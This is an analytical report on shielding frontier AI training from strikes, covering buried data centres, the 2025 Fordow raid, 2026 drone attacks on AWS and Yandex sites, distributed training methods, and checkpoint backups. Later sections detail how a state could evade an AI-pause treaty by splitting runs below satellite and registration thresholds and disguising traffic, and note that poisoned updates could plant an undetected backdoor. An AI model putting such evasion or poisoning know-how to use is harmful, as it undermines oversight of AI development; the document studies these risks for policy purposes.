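No known underground data centre is close to the size of the largest surface sites. ServerNews' *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (2026) mentions one in a former Soviet military bunker near Moscow, another planned for a wartime air-raid shelter in Gothenburg, and Oracle's plan for a site 50 metres below ground in Israel. Norway's Lefdal mine is among the largest. Its operator advertises room for about 200 MW and cools the servers with water from a fjord. That is a fifth of the capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle site but slightly more than the 170 MW of Huawei's Horinger site. A Chinese project of Horinger's size could therefore fit in an existing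 mine, but a leading American one would need a larger underground site than any known today.

### Getting the heat out

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the owner has to carry it out of the mountain. The flow of water needed is

Q = P / (ρ × c × ΔT)

where P is the heat in watts, ρ the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre), c its specific heat (about 4,190 joules per kilogram per degree) and ΔT the rise in its temperature. For 1 GW and a rise of 10 °C, Q is about 24 cubic metres a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. If the water moves at three metres a second, it needs one pipe more than three metres wide to bring it in and another to take it out. Letting the water warm by 20 °C would halve the flow. Cooling with outside air would be far worse. At a rise of 15 °C the site would need about 55,000 cubic metres of air a second,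 and at ten metres a second that air would have to pass through an opening three-quarters the size of a football pitch.

Tunnels through rock can carry that much water, since Dinorwig can pass more than ten times as much. But the pipes have to run either to a river, a lake or the sea, which leaves an intake and an outlet to hit, or to evaporative cooling towers, which have to stand in the open air. The towers need only about 0.4 cubic metres of fresh water a second to replace what evaporates. The power supply is also exposed, because a gigawatt normally arrives over high-voltage lines through outdoor substations. The owner could put generators underground, but they need fuel, air and an exhaust, and they add heat of their own.

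A reservoir inside the mountain would let the site run only briefly after losing its outside cooling. To absorb 1 GW of heat for one day while warming by 40 °C, it would need to hold about 500,000 cubic metres of water, more than the volume of the halls for the racks.

Burial protects the chips better than it protects the training run, because an attacker who wrecks the intakes or the substations can still stop the work until they are repaired. The delay could last months, since large transformers can take years to replace, as Hendrycks and colleagues note in a passage on attacks against the grid. An owner who hollowed out a mountain would have good reason to keep spare transformers and pumps inside it to shorten any delay.

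### Rock, bombs and Fordow

The depth of rock needed depends on the attacker. The heaviest conventional bunker-busting bomb known to be in service is the American GBU-57, which weighs about 13.6 tonnes. It is usually said to penetrate 60 metres before exploding, but the depth depends heavily on the ground. A standard formula from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, gives only five or six metres in strong rock at an impact speed of 300 metres a second, compared with several tens of metres in soft soil. The explosion then cracks the rock further down, and a second bomb can enter the same hole.

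The United States first used the GBU-57 in combat in June 2025, when B-2 bombers dropped twelve on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies under an estimated 80 to 90 metres of mountain. Two specialists had begun studying the site in 2009. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later said the planners had aimed at two ventilation shafts, which Iran had covered with concrete shortly before the attack. At each shaft, the first bomb was meant to remove the concrete and the next four to fly down and explode inside the plant, with the sixth as a spare. Iran had also filled the tunnel entrances with earth, which may have kept out some of the blast but meant its own engineers would have to dig their way back in.

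The extent of the bomb damage is still disputed. President Trump said the attack had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, made with low confidence, put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe said several key sites would take years to rebuild, and in July the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, expected very significant damage at Fordow, partly because centrifuges are sensitive to vibration, but thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. These estimates are hard to compare because most cover the whole programme, including equipment and uranium that Iran may have kept elsewhere.

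The bombs dropped on Fordow were aimed at its ventilation shafts, which is more worrying for a buried data centre than the depth they reached. Fordow needed little ventilation because a few thousand centrifuges use at most a few megawatts, whereas a gigawatt of chips needs much larger openings. A designer can put bends and blast doors in the tunnels so that no bomb has a straight path to the halls, though this makes the site slower and more expensive to build. Chips would probably survive more shaking than centrifuges because they have no fast-spinning rotors. An attacker that cannot tell what is left after a raid must either bomb again or accept the risk that the raid failed.

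Fordow is also a poor guide to what China could do to an American bunker. Israel had spent days destroying Iranian air defences before the B-2s arrived. China is not known to have a conventional bomb as heavy as the GBU-57, or a stealth bomber in service that could carry one to the United States. China would probably need nuclear weapons to reach chips under 80 metres of American rock. It would more likely hit the surface equipment or use sabotage.

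### The strikes of 2026

The drones that hit data centres in 2026 typically carried tens of kilograms of explosive, far less than a GBU-57, but still put sites out of action. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it, according to the company notice quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). The strikes also disrupted the power supply and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

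Amazon groups its data centres into availability zones so that customers can keep running if one zone fails. In Bahrain a second zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. Most customers there had already moved their work abroad, as Amazon had advised. More than six months after the first strikes, Amazon still could not restore Bahrain or one of its three Emirati zones, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, another Reuters report, published in The Times of Israel. Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

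In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, within four days. A fire shut the site at Sasovo on 8 October. The next day drones knocked out several modules at Kaluga, which Yandex had designed for 63 MW, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. On 11 October the site at Vladimir went down completely. The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* reports that the attack on Vladimir also damaged electrical substations and cut power to parts of the city. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed to have shot down 479 drones that night, but even if that is true, enough got through to take the site down.

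Yandex recovered faster than Amazon. Its key cloud services were running again by 23 October, and it declared the emergency over on 18 November, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026). Engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that usually takes months, a Yandex manager said in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Yandex still had two large data centres near Moscow. A source who knew its systems had warned that losing one site would be bearable but losing three could endanger core services, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*.

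The evidence most relevant to AI projects is what happened to Yandex's three supercomputers at Sasovo and Vladimir, which the company used mainly to train neural networks. UA.News relayed an early report that the attacks might have disabled all three. Yandex later said the machines were undamaged and it had moved them to other sites, according to 24 Chasa's *„Яндекс" загуби безвъзвратно 3% от облачните си данни след атаките*, which cites Reuters. Yandex has an interest in playing down its losses, and no outsider has confirmed its account. If it is accurate, small warheads stopped the buildings from working but left the most valuable machines intact. Their Nvidia A100 chips would have been hard to replace because American export controls keep them out of Russia.

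A drone attack of the same size would damage a smaller share of a frontier site, since Kaluga's design capacity is about 6% of New Carlisle's power. That is little reassurance, because an attacker who can send hundreds of drones in a night can also aim more of them at one campus, starting with its substations.

### What the Emirates and Russia plan to build

Soon after the March strikes, the Emirates began reviewing their plans to build a 5 GW campus on a single ten-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. Four people familiar with the project told Reuters that it will probably now become a network of data centres across the country. The Straits Times lists other changes under consideration, including air defences, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and putting some facilities underground. Officials might put the sites that hold the most sensitive data, such as the armed forces', inside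 mountains. The first gigawatt will go ahead on the original site with some modifications. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect costs or timetables, and G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was progressing as planned.

Russia's plans for burial are also modest. In November Vedomosti's *«Ростелеком» займется строительством подземных дата-центров* (2026) reported that Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecoms company, was in talks with the mining company Norilsk Nickel about an underground data centre. A Rostelecom executive described burial as the third level of protection, after backup copies at a reserve site and a network of distant data centres. Norilsk Nickel has mining experience, its own power stations and spare electricity. Artyom Semenikhin, an independent analyst, expects Russia to have five to ten buried sites by 2031, at 5 to 10 MW each. The top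 of that range is 100 MW in total, less than a tenth of New Carlisle's capacity.

The governor of Kemerovo, a coal-mining region, has suggested building data centres in worked-out pits, where a pit 300 metres deep could hold a building of 10 to 16 storeys. An open pit would hide the building from the side and might supply cooling water, but drones and missiles come from above, so the building would still need a strong roof.

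Both countries want to keep banks, ministries and armed forces working through a war, and a small bunker with good copies of the data is enough for that. Neither is planning to bury a frontier training cluster. Their projects will show whether builders can control costs and water underground, but will provide little evidence about how to cool a gigawatt data centre there.

### Cheaper protection

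Most owners will settle for less than burial. The Russian digital ministry's guidelines, first reported in Kommersant's *Минцифры утвердило рекомендации по защите от БПЛА для участников рынка ЦОДов*, sort data centres into three categories by the harm their loss would do. The guidelines favour burial for the top category, which covers sites whose loss would disrupt key state functions for an hour or more. They recommend making existing sites harder to see from the air and giving them layered defences. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* adds that operators have already begun installing anti-drone nets.

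A net or screen works by making a drone explode before it reaches a wall or cooling unit. Patrikeyev estimates that protective structures add 5–10% to the cost of a surface data centre. Roman Chustuzian, an investor quoted in SIA's *ЦОДы защитят от дронов* (2026), gives the same range for shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections, and compares it with losing 87% of a site's value and months of work. On those figures, the protection pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that loss by about 6 to 12 percentage points. Burial, at a premium of 30–40%, would have to lower the chance by 34 to 46 points, so it makes sense only for an owner who thinks an attack quite likely. These calculations leave out the lost months, which a state racing a rival may value far more than the building.

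Spacing halls apart is also cheap, and it barely affects training because a signal crosses a kilometre of fibre in about five millionths of a second. The distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of the explosive's weight, so a warhead ten times heavier reaches about twice as far. A single drone is unlikely to knock out two halls a few hundred metres apart. Giving each hall its own substation and cooling plant would help more than distance alone, because one hit on a shared substation could stop them all.

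These defences help much less against a great power. Nets don't stop ballistic missiles, and jamming does little against one that steers by its own instruments. Spacing the halls apart forces the attacker to use a missile for each, but Abilene has eight buildings, and China and the United States each have far more missiles than that. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend a surface data centre from hypersonic missiles. This may be slightly too strong, since Ukraine has reported shooting down Russian Kinzhals with American Patriot interceptors. But a defender has to stop nearly every missile, and interceptors are scarce and expensive. Russia's experience with drones suggests that stopping nearly every attack is hard even when the targets are slow.

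Cheap protection still has some value against a great power because it can remove the option of a small, deniable attack with a few drones launched from a nearby field. A rival would then have to choose between sabotage and an open missile strike on another nuclear power's territory, which is a much bigger decision. Some of these measures are also quick to build. Industry representatives in *Российские ЦОДы защитят от атак дронов* (2026) estimate that extra infrastructure takes six to twelve months, which is short enough to be useful for sites already under construction.

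### Hackers and insiders

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a buried project still faces hacking and insider threats. The centrifuges that Stuxnet attacked at Natanz, in Iran, were in underground halls. Their control systems had no internet connection, and the worm probably got in on USB drives or through contractors. An AI project would be harder to isolate, because researchers need to reach the machines, engineers need to update the software, and somebody has to bring in new chips every year or two. A mountain with two guarded entrances makes it easier to search people and equipment, which helps prevent theft, but it gives no protection against an engineer who is authorised to be inside.

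A saboteur could also tamper with pumps, cables or concrete during the years of construction. When the United States was building a new embassy in Moscow, Soviet workers put listening devices into the structure. American officials stopped the work in 1985, later replaced the top floors, and did not open the building until 2000.

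## Can training be spread over many sites?

A buried data centre still stops working if an attacker cuts its power or cooling. An owner who divides a training run among many sites can lose some of them and keep training. Ordinary training makes this difficult because all the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data every few seconds. To get around this, the owner can join a few large campuses with very fast private cables, or change the training method so that distant sites exchange data less often.

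Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that policy debates often confuse a company training across several of its own clusters with a community pooling computers over the internet. A state protecting its project would resemble the company, but much of the published experience comes from small firms and volunteers.

### Why training normally happens in one place

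In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model. At every step, each group processes its share of a batch of data and calculates a gradient, a set of adjustments with one number for each weight. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change to their copies. They can't start the next step until this is done, so every group has to wait for the slowest one. The chips within a group depend on each other even more, because a large model does not fit on one chip and they must exchange partial results many times in each step.

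Suppose that a model has a trillion weights and that each number in the gradient takes up two bytes. The gradient is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and a link that carries 100 gigabits a second (Gbit/s) needs 160 seconds to send it. If the calculation for each step takes 20 seconds, the chips spend eight-ninths of their time waiting. In general, training takes longer by a factor of

1 + t / (H × s)

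where t is the time one exchange takes, s the time the chips need for one step, and H the number of steps between exchanges. With t at 160 seconds, s at 20 and H at 1, the factor is 9. If the sites exchange data only every 100 steps, it falls to 1.08. A much faster link would also bring it close to 1.

Household connections are much slower than the link in this example. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years over links of 60 megabits a second (Mbit/s).

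### Joining large campuses with fibre

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives the most detailed plan for a faster link. It describes a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power station with spare capacity, and 4,800 km of new fibre would join the sites in a ring. The links between neighbouring sites would carry 6 million Gbit/s, about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Signals would cross the whole network in about 24 milliseconds, so distance would be a minor problem.

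The plan assumes a model with 72 trillion weights and training steps of about five seconds. Each exchange between sites would take less than a quarter of a second, so a 100-day run would last at most five days longer than on a single campus. By the plan's figures, the network would cost about $410 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, excluding chips, and far less than the cost of burying one site.

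Companies have already split training between data centres. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to link its largest AI sites across several regions. But a run across ten or twenty distant campuses would be much harder to coordinate.

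Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can find enough electricity, because a network of sites needs more permits and more complicated software, and has more points of failure. But American utilities take over 55 months to process requests for connections of 200 MW or more, which may push companies towards several smaller sites. A network that companies built to get enough electricity could then also give a government some protection against attack. The United States already has several campuses of around a gigawatt, but they serve competing companies, which would have to share a training run to use the campuses as a network.

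### DiLoCo and its successors

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It works in rounds.

1. Every site starts with the same weights and trains on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
2. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, which gives the total change it has made.
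3. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
4. A second procedure, the outer update, applies the average to the starting weights. It also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so that changes on which several rounds agree build up.
5. All the sites load the result and begin the next round.

If θ stands for the starting weights, θₘ for the weights at site m after its local steps, and M for the number of sites, the average change is

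Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

The original experiments ran up to 500 local steps between exchanges, which cut traffic by a factor of up to 500 with only a small loss of quality. Quality falls because each site trains on different data, so their copies of the model diverge between exchanges. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates from later experiments that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute.

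Later versions reduced the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends the model in pieces at different times, and the sites keep training while each piece is in transit. SparseLoCo, from the same year, sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096 and rounds each to 2 bits. It saves whatever it leaves out and adds it to the next round, so small changes still count eventually. For the trillion-weight model in the example, SparseLoCo would shrink each exchange from 2 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes, which the 100 Gbit/s link could carry in just over two seconds.

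Sites using these methods still have to wait for each other at every exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that wait. Its groups of chips, called learners, train continuously and send updates to a central synchroniser that runs on ordinary processors. The synchroniser waits for a minimum number of learners, allows the others a short grace period, and then combines the updates it has received, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data. If a learner drops out, the synchroniser continues without it, and the learner can catch up when it returns.

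Researchers disagree about how much quality a large project would lose. Douillard and colleagues found that, for models with up to 9 billion weights, training with eight learners worked about as well as ordinary training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulator built from published experiments, which predicts larger losses. In one example, seven small sites training a model with 160 billion weights get only about 60% of the value of their compute. Rahman, who works at MIRI, says that such extrapolations tend to be pessimistic. But benchmark scores change slowly with compute, so similar scores could hide a real loss. If a state needed 50% more compute, a 100-day run on the same chips would take 150 days, whether or not anyone attacked it. Using private fibre would add only five days to the 100-day run.

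### The largest runs so far

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes, roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The table compares xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run in 2025, with three runs carried out over the internet. Some of the table's compute figures come from this formula.

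| Run | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 at once | computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 at once | computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 over 40 days | 63% of a central cluster's |
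| Grok 4 (2025) | not public | not public | about 5 × 10²⁶ | one developer | not public |

Covenant-72B is the largest of the three internet runs, but it used only about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, joined and left freely (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but Covenant-72B did worse on several other tests. The comparison shows that the method works at this size, but because Llama 2 dates from 2023, it is only weak evidence about how the method compares with today's frontier.

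The efficiency figure for Covenant-72B is also uncertain. Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication in each round, over links with a download speed of 500 Mbit/s. But their compression method produces updates of about 2 gigabytes each, and a participant had to download up to 19. At 500 Mbit/s that would take about ten minutes, so the chips would be busy at most two-thirds of the time. The links may have been eight times faster, if Lidin and colleagues wrote megabits but meant megabytes.

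Participants in Pluralis-8B mostly used consumer graphics cards, which have too little memory for a large model, so the developers divided the model's layers among the cards (*Agora*, 2026). Even with this equipment, the run reached 63% of a central cluster's efficiency. Another internet run, Consilience, went less well. Its model had 40 billion weights and was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, but Lidin and colleagues measured its MMLU score at 24.2%, about what guessing would give.

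Epoch AI finds that training runs conducted over the internet have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but doubts that they will catch up this decade. The main obstacle is that small developers cannot gather enough chips. A government that controlled its country's largest data centres would not have that problem. A state could therefore do more than the size of past internet runs suggests, although nobody has tested these methods near frontier scale.

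### Reinforcement learning

Developers now put much of their compute into reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread over many sites. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The machines that generate the attempts do not need to exchange data with each other. They send back only text and need new weights only occasionally. They can keep working while new weights arrive, because they can use weights that are two to five updates old.

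Prime Intellect, an American company, used this approach for INTELLECT-2. More than 800 nodes helped train the model, which has 32 billion weights, and generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the weights, according to Epoch AI. With that ratio, an owner could scatter 80% of the compute and keep the other 20% together. An attacker would then target the 20%, so the owner would do best to protect it most heavily or keep a second group of chips ready to take over. Prime Intellect ran its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster, so the approach still needs testing at a larger scale.

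### How many sites an attacker would have to destroy

Suppose ten equal sites share a training run and an attacker destroys three. The project keeps 70% of its capacity, so the remaining work takes about 1.43 times as long (1/0.7). A 100-day run attacked on its first day would finish about 43 days late, and one attacked halfway through would finish about 21 days late. This assumes that recent checkpoints survive and that the software can continue without the lost sites.

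Delaney counted an attack as successful if it delayed the run by at least six months. Destroying six of the ten sites on the first day would delay it by 150 days, which is not enough. The attacker would have to destroy seven, or more if it struck later. The owner could shorten the delay by bringing in chips from other work.

Spreading training over many sites helps most against sabotage and small raids, since a team that can cut the power to one campus may struggle to do it at seven on the same night. It helps less against a great power's missiles or a drone campaign like Ukraine's against Yandex. But an attack on seven sites across a country is much harder to present as a limited strike than an attack on one. Wildeford and Delaney are therefore right that distributed training weakens the threat of targeted strikes, though the threat of a large war remains.

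Ordinary software would make the losses worse, because one failed site can stop all the others. Douillard and colleagues simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one every 26 seconds on average across the cluster. Ordinary training did useful work only 27% of the time. Software that regrouped the surviving chips after each failure raised this to 58%, and eight decoupled learners raised it to 88%, with little effect on model quality. Unlike these failures, an attack destroys many chips at once and permanently, but the synchroniser in most of the tests needed only one working learner to continue.

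The method also lets new chips join during a run. In a test with a small model, doubling the number of learners for half the computation cut the training time by a quarter. In another test, learners on different generations of Google's chips trained together without losing quality. An owner could therefore replace a bombed site with older chips from elsewhere without restarting the run.

### Weak points that the sites share

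Training spread over ten sites depends on the network that connects them. Epoch AI's network would run for thousands of kilometres along major highways, and nobody could guard all of it. The sites would be connected in a ring, so a single cut would leave them linked in a chain, but a second would split the chain in two. Sites that exchange data rarely could instead use the ordinary internet, which routes traffic around many kinds of damage. An owner could prepare for both methods and switch to rare exchanges if someone cut the private fibre. The owner would need to check beforehand that switching in the middle of a run did not harm the model.

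The sites may also share a power supply. All 23 sites in Epoch AI's plan are in the eastern United States, most of which is on one interconnected grid, and gas power stations can depend on the same pipelines. Spreading the sites over separate grids would reduce this risk but might require longer cables.

An attack on one site could spread to the others through software, because every site runs much the same code and accepts changes from the rest. A hacker who controlled one site could send out corrupted updates, which would reach every copy of the model at the next exchange. Strangers could join the training of Covenant-72B, so its developers had to guard against this. They tested samples of the updates to see whether these improved the model, left out the bad ones, and scaled the rest so that no participant could dominate. A state could use the same checks, but they mainly screen for updates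 that make the model worse, so they could miss a backdoor that doesn't affect its normal performance.

Dispersal also gives spies more targets. If each of ten sites holds a full copy of the model's weights, a thief can choose the site with the weakest security, although the extra copies also make the weights harder to destroy. If the owner divided the model's layers among the sites, no site would hold the whole model, but losing one could stop the others unless the owner duplicated every part. More sites also need more technicians, any of whom a rival could recruit. Even with many sites, the few researchers who understand the whole run may still work in the same building.

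### Finding a distributed run

Spreading training over ten large campuses does not make the campuses harder to see. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, which is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Their *Is a pause enforceable?* concludes that a ban on large training runs would probably become unenforceable once a dangerous run needed fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That threshold could be higher if the owner actively hid its sites.

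A state could try to build many sites just below this size. It would need 76 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents to equal the computing power of the record single site of May 2026. If the loss that Epoch AI estimates for eight sites kept growing at the same rate, training across all 76 would take about 2.3 times as much compute as training at one site for the same result. The 76 sites would then perform like a single site with about 330,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates far beyond the number of sites in the experiments, but it suggests that a rich state could hide a substantial run from satellites if it could obtain the chips secretly.

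Much smaller sites would be less efficient still. MIRI has proposed a treaty, led by the United States and China, to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. The treaty's original draft required owners to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. It also counted separate groups of chips as one cluster if they worked together or had links faster than 25 Gbit/s. Distributed training would therefore already have been illegal under this draft, but the owner of a small group of chips could have denied that it was part of a larger cluster.

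Rahman simulated how much training an evader could do with clusters below the limit and links of only 100 Mbit/s. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 34 clusters and about $31 million of hardware. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth the size of Grok 4's, would need 4,706 clusters and $3.8 billion of hardware. The larger run would produce a model only about as good as one from an efficient central run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 copies of the model, so the figures for thousands of clusters are very uncertain.

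The old rule left a gap because it set the registration threshold by processing power alone. An evader could put 50 older Nvidia A100 chips in one cluster and stay below 16 H100-equivalents, while having 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory for training a large model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) proposed that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of this memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An unregistered cluster could then hold only 16 A100s instead of 50. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many clusters.

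The new rule would still allow the cheapest arrangement that Rahman found for the 10²⁶ run, which uses clusters of exactly 16 H100s. The memory threshold mainly makes it harder for evaders to use cheap older chips with plenty of memory, so a treaty would need other ways to catch the largest secret runs.

Monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to reveal a training run spread over many sites. In Rahman's model, a cluster can contribute to a run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 40 Mbit/s of traffic, which is below the average upload speed of an American household. The owner could also disguise the traffic by encrypting it and varying its timing. Capping every connection at 10 Mbit/s would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run to $2.8 billion, but few governments would impose that on the public.

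Tracking chips from the factory onwards is more promising, because an inefficient network needs more chips than a central cluster. A government could also require chips to answer signals from nearby servers. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. MIRI also relies on surprise inspections and on rewards and protection for whistleblowers. A network of thousands of clusters would need technicians to install and repair them, and any one of those technicians could reveal it.

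A secret network of tiny clusters also makes more sense under a treaty than in a race. Rahman allows the evader about two years per run, assuming that a treaty has slowed progress elsewhere. At the present rate of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months is not worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. To finish within that limit, the evader would need more than five times as many clusters. In one ordinary data centre, the 75,000 chips in the 10²⁶ example could do the same computing in about a month.

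## Copies of model weights and when an attack comes too late

Dispersal makes a training run less dependent on any one site. Once the run ends, its owner has a set of model weights, which is much easier to protect. Few owners could afford a spare frontier cluster, but a 10 Gbit/s link can copy a trillion-weight model of 2 terabytes in about 27 minutes. An attacker who wants to destroy the model has to find every copy without knowing how many there are.

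Even the owner of a model may not know where all the copies of its weights are. In a talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, though she expected labs to increasingly confine weights to data centres.

### What each backup lets its owner resume

Finished weights are enough to run a model, but resuming an interrupted training run takes a checkpoint, which also holds the optimizer state. This state typically consists of a more precise copy of every weight and two running averages of its recent adjustments, which help set the size of the next one. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts a checkpoint at 14 bytes per weight, seven times the size of the weights alone. An NVIDIA engineering post gives 782 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights, about six times the size of the weights. According to *DataStates-LLM*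 (2026), a run cannot restart successfully without the optimizer state. Someone who has only the weights can still train them further, but has to build up new averages first and will not continue the original run exactly.

| What survives | Size for a trillion weights | Time over 10 Gbit/s | What its holder can do, given enough chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | 2 TB | 27 minutes | Run the model or adapt it |
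| Training checkpoint | 14 TB | 3 hours | Resume the run, with the code and data |
| Code and training data | probably 10 TB or more | 2 hours or more | Start the run again |
| Know-how | no fixed size | no fixed time | Design new models |

Know-how is the hardest of these to destroy. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that it is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories. They treat this as a security problem because one overheard conversation can give away an important technique. But it also helps an owner under attack, since bombing a data centre leaves most of the know-how intact.

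Developers have practice at resuming training from checkpoints. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta had 419 unexpected failures, or about one every three hours. Han and colleagues' system keeps recent changes in the memory of each machine and of a neighbouring one, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage less often. They chose a neighbour in the same rack because single machines fail far more often than whole racks. An attack on a data centre would destroy both copies, and also the remote storage if it were on the same campus, so an owner who expects an attack has to send checkpoints further away.

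NVIDIA describes saving a checkpoint every 30 minutes as standard practice. For the trillion-weight model, sending every checkpoint off site would take a link of about 62 Gbit/s. With a 10 Gbit/s link, the owner could send one every three hours and would lose at most about six hours' work. The owner should also keep some older checkpoints, in case a saboteur has been quietly corrupting the run for weeks.

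### When the window for denial narrows

Off-site checkpoints change how the window for denial (the time in which an attack could still succeed) narrows during a training run. Suppose that a run should take D days, that an attacker destroys the cluster on day t, and that the owner can immediately switch to other chips that work at a fraction r of the original speed. With a recent checkpoint, only the remaining work is slower:

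delay = (D − t) × (1/r − 1)

Without one, the owner has to start again:

delay = t + D × (1/r − 1)

If a training run takes 100 days and the replacement chips are half as fast, an attack on day 90 delays an owner with a checkpoint by 10 days and an owner without one by 190, just over the six months that Delaney counts as success. For an attack on day 10, the delays are 90 days with a checkpoint and 110 without. An attacker therefore does best to wait until the run is almost over if the owner has no off-site checkpoints. With good backups, an attack does the most damage at the start, when the attacker knows least about what the model will be able to do.

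The opportunity for an effective attack shrinks sharply when training ends, because the owner no longer needs the large cluster, only enough chips to hold this model's weights in memory. With 80 gigabytes on each Nvidia H100, that takes at least 25 chips, and perhaps 32 with working space. Rounding the weights to fewer bits reduces the number but makes the model somewhat worse.

Wide deployment further shortens the time in which an attack can succeed. A company that serves millions of customers runs the same model in many data centres, some of them perhaps abroad, so an attacker would have to destroy much of a commercial cloud to eliminate the model. If the company publishes the weights, no attack can undo the release.

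A lab's most dangerous model may never be copied widely. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues expect in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) that as labs approach fully automated AI research, the value of their models will come increasingly from internal research and less from customers. A model used mainly for internal research might exist in only two or three places when a rival most wants to destroy it.

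### What surviving weights can do without their cluster

An owner who keeps the weights but loses most of the chips can do less work with the model. A chatbot that served a hundred million people might serve one million. The owner also cannot train a successor on the same schedule. An attack on the chips after the model is finished therefore still denies the owner much of the model's benefit in most military or commercial uses.

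A model that can do AI research is a harder case. To illustrate an intelligence recursion, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. They suggest that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. The speed-up would depend on having enough chips to run those copies.

Generating one token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, so a copy of a trillion-weight model that writes 50 tokens a second needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ at best, and perhaps a fifth of that when generating text. Each copy therefore needs roughly half a chip, and the research staff of 10,000 copies needs roughly 5,000 chips. That is less than 1% of the capacity of the largest single site as of May 2026. If a country had a million H100-equivalents and an attacker destroyed 99%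 of them, the remaining 10,000 could run the whole research staff using half their capacity. The estimate would be higher if the model kept long documents in its working memory, and lower if it used only some of its weights for each token.

Training a successor takes far more compute. At 40% of their peak speed, the 5,000 spare chips would need about eight years to repeat a run the size of Grok 4's, while the original million would have needed about two weeks. The attack would therefore delay a successor by years, unless the AI researchers could find ways to train with less compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Four halvings would cut the eight years to six months. They would take 32 months at the historical pace, or just over three months at ten times that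 pace.

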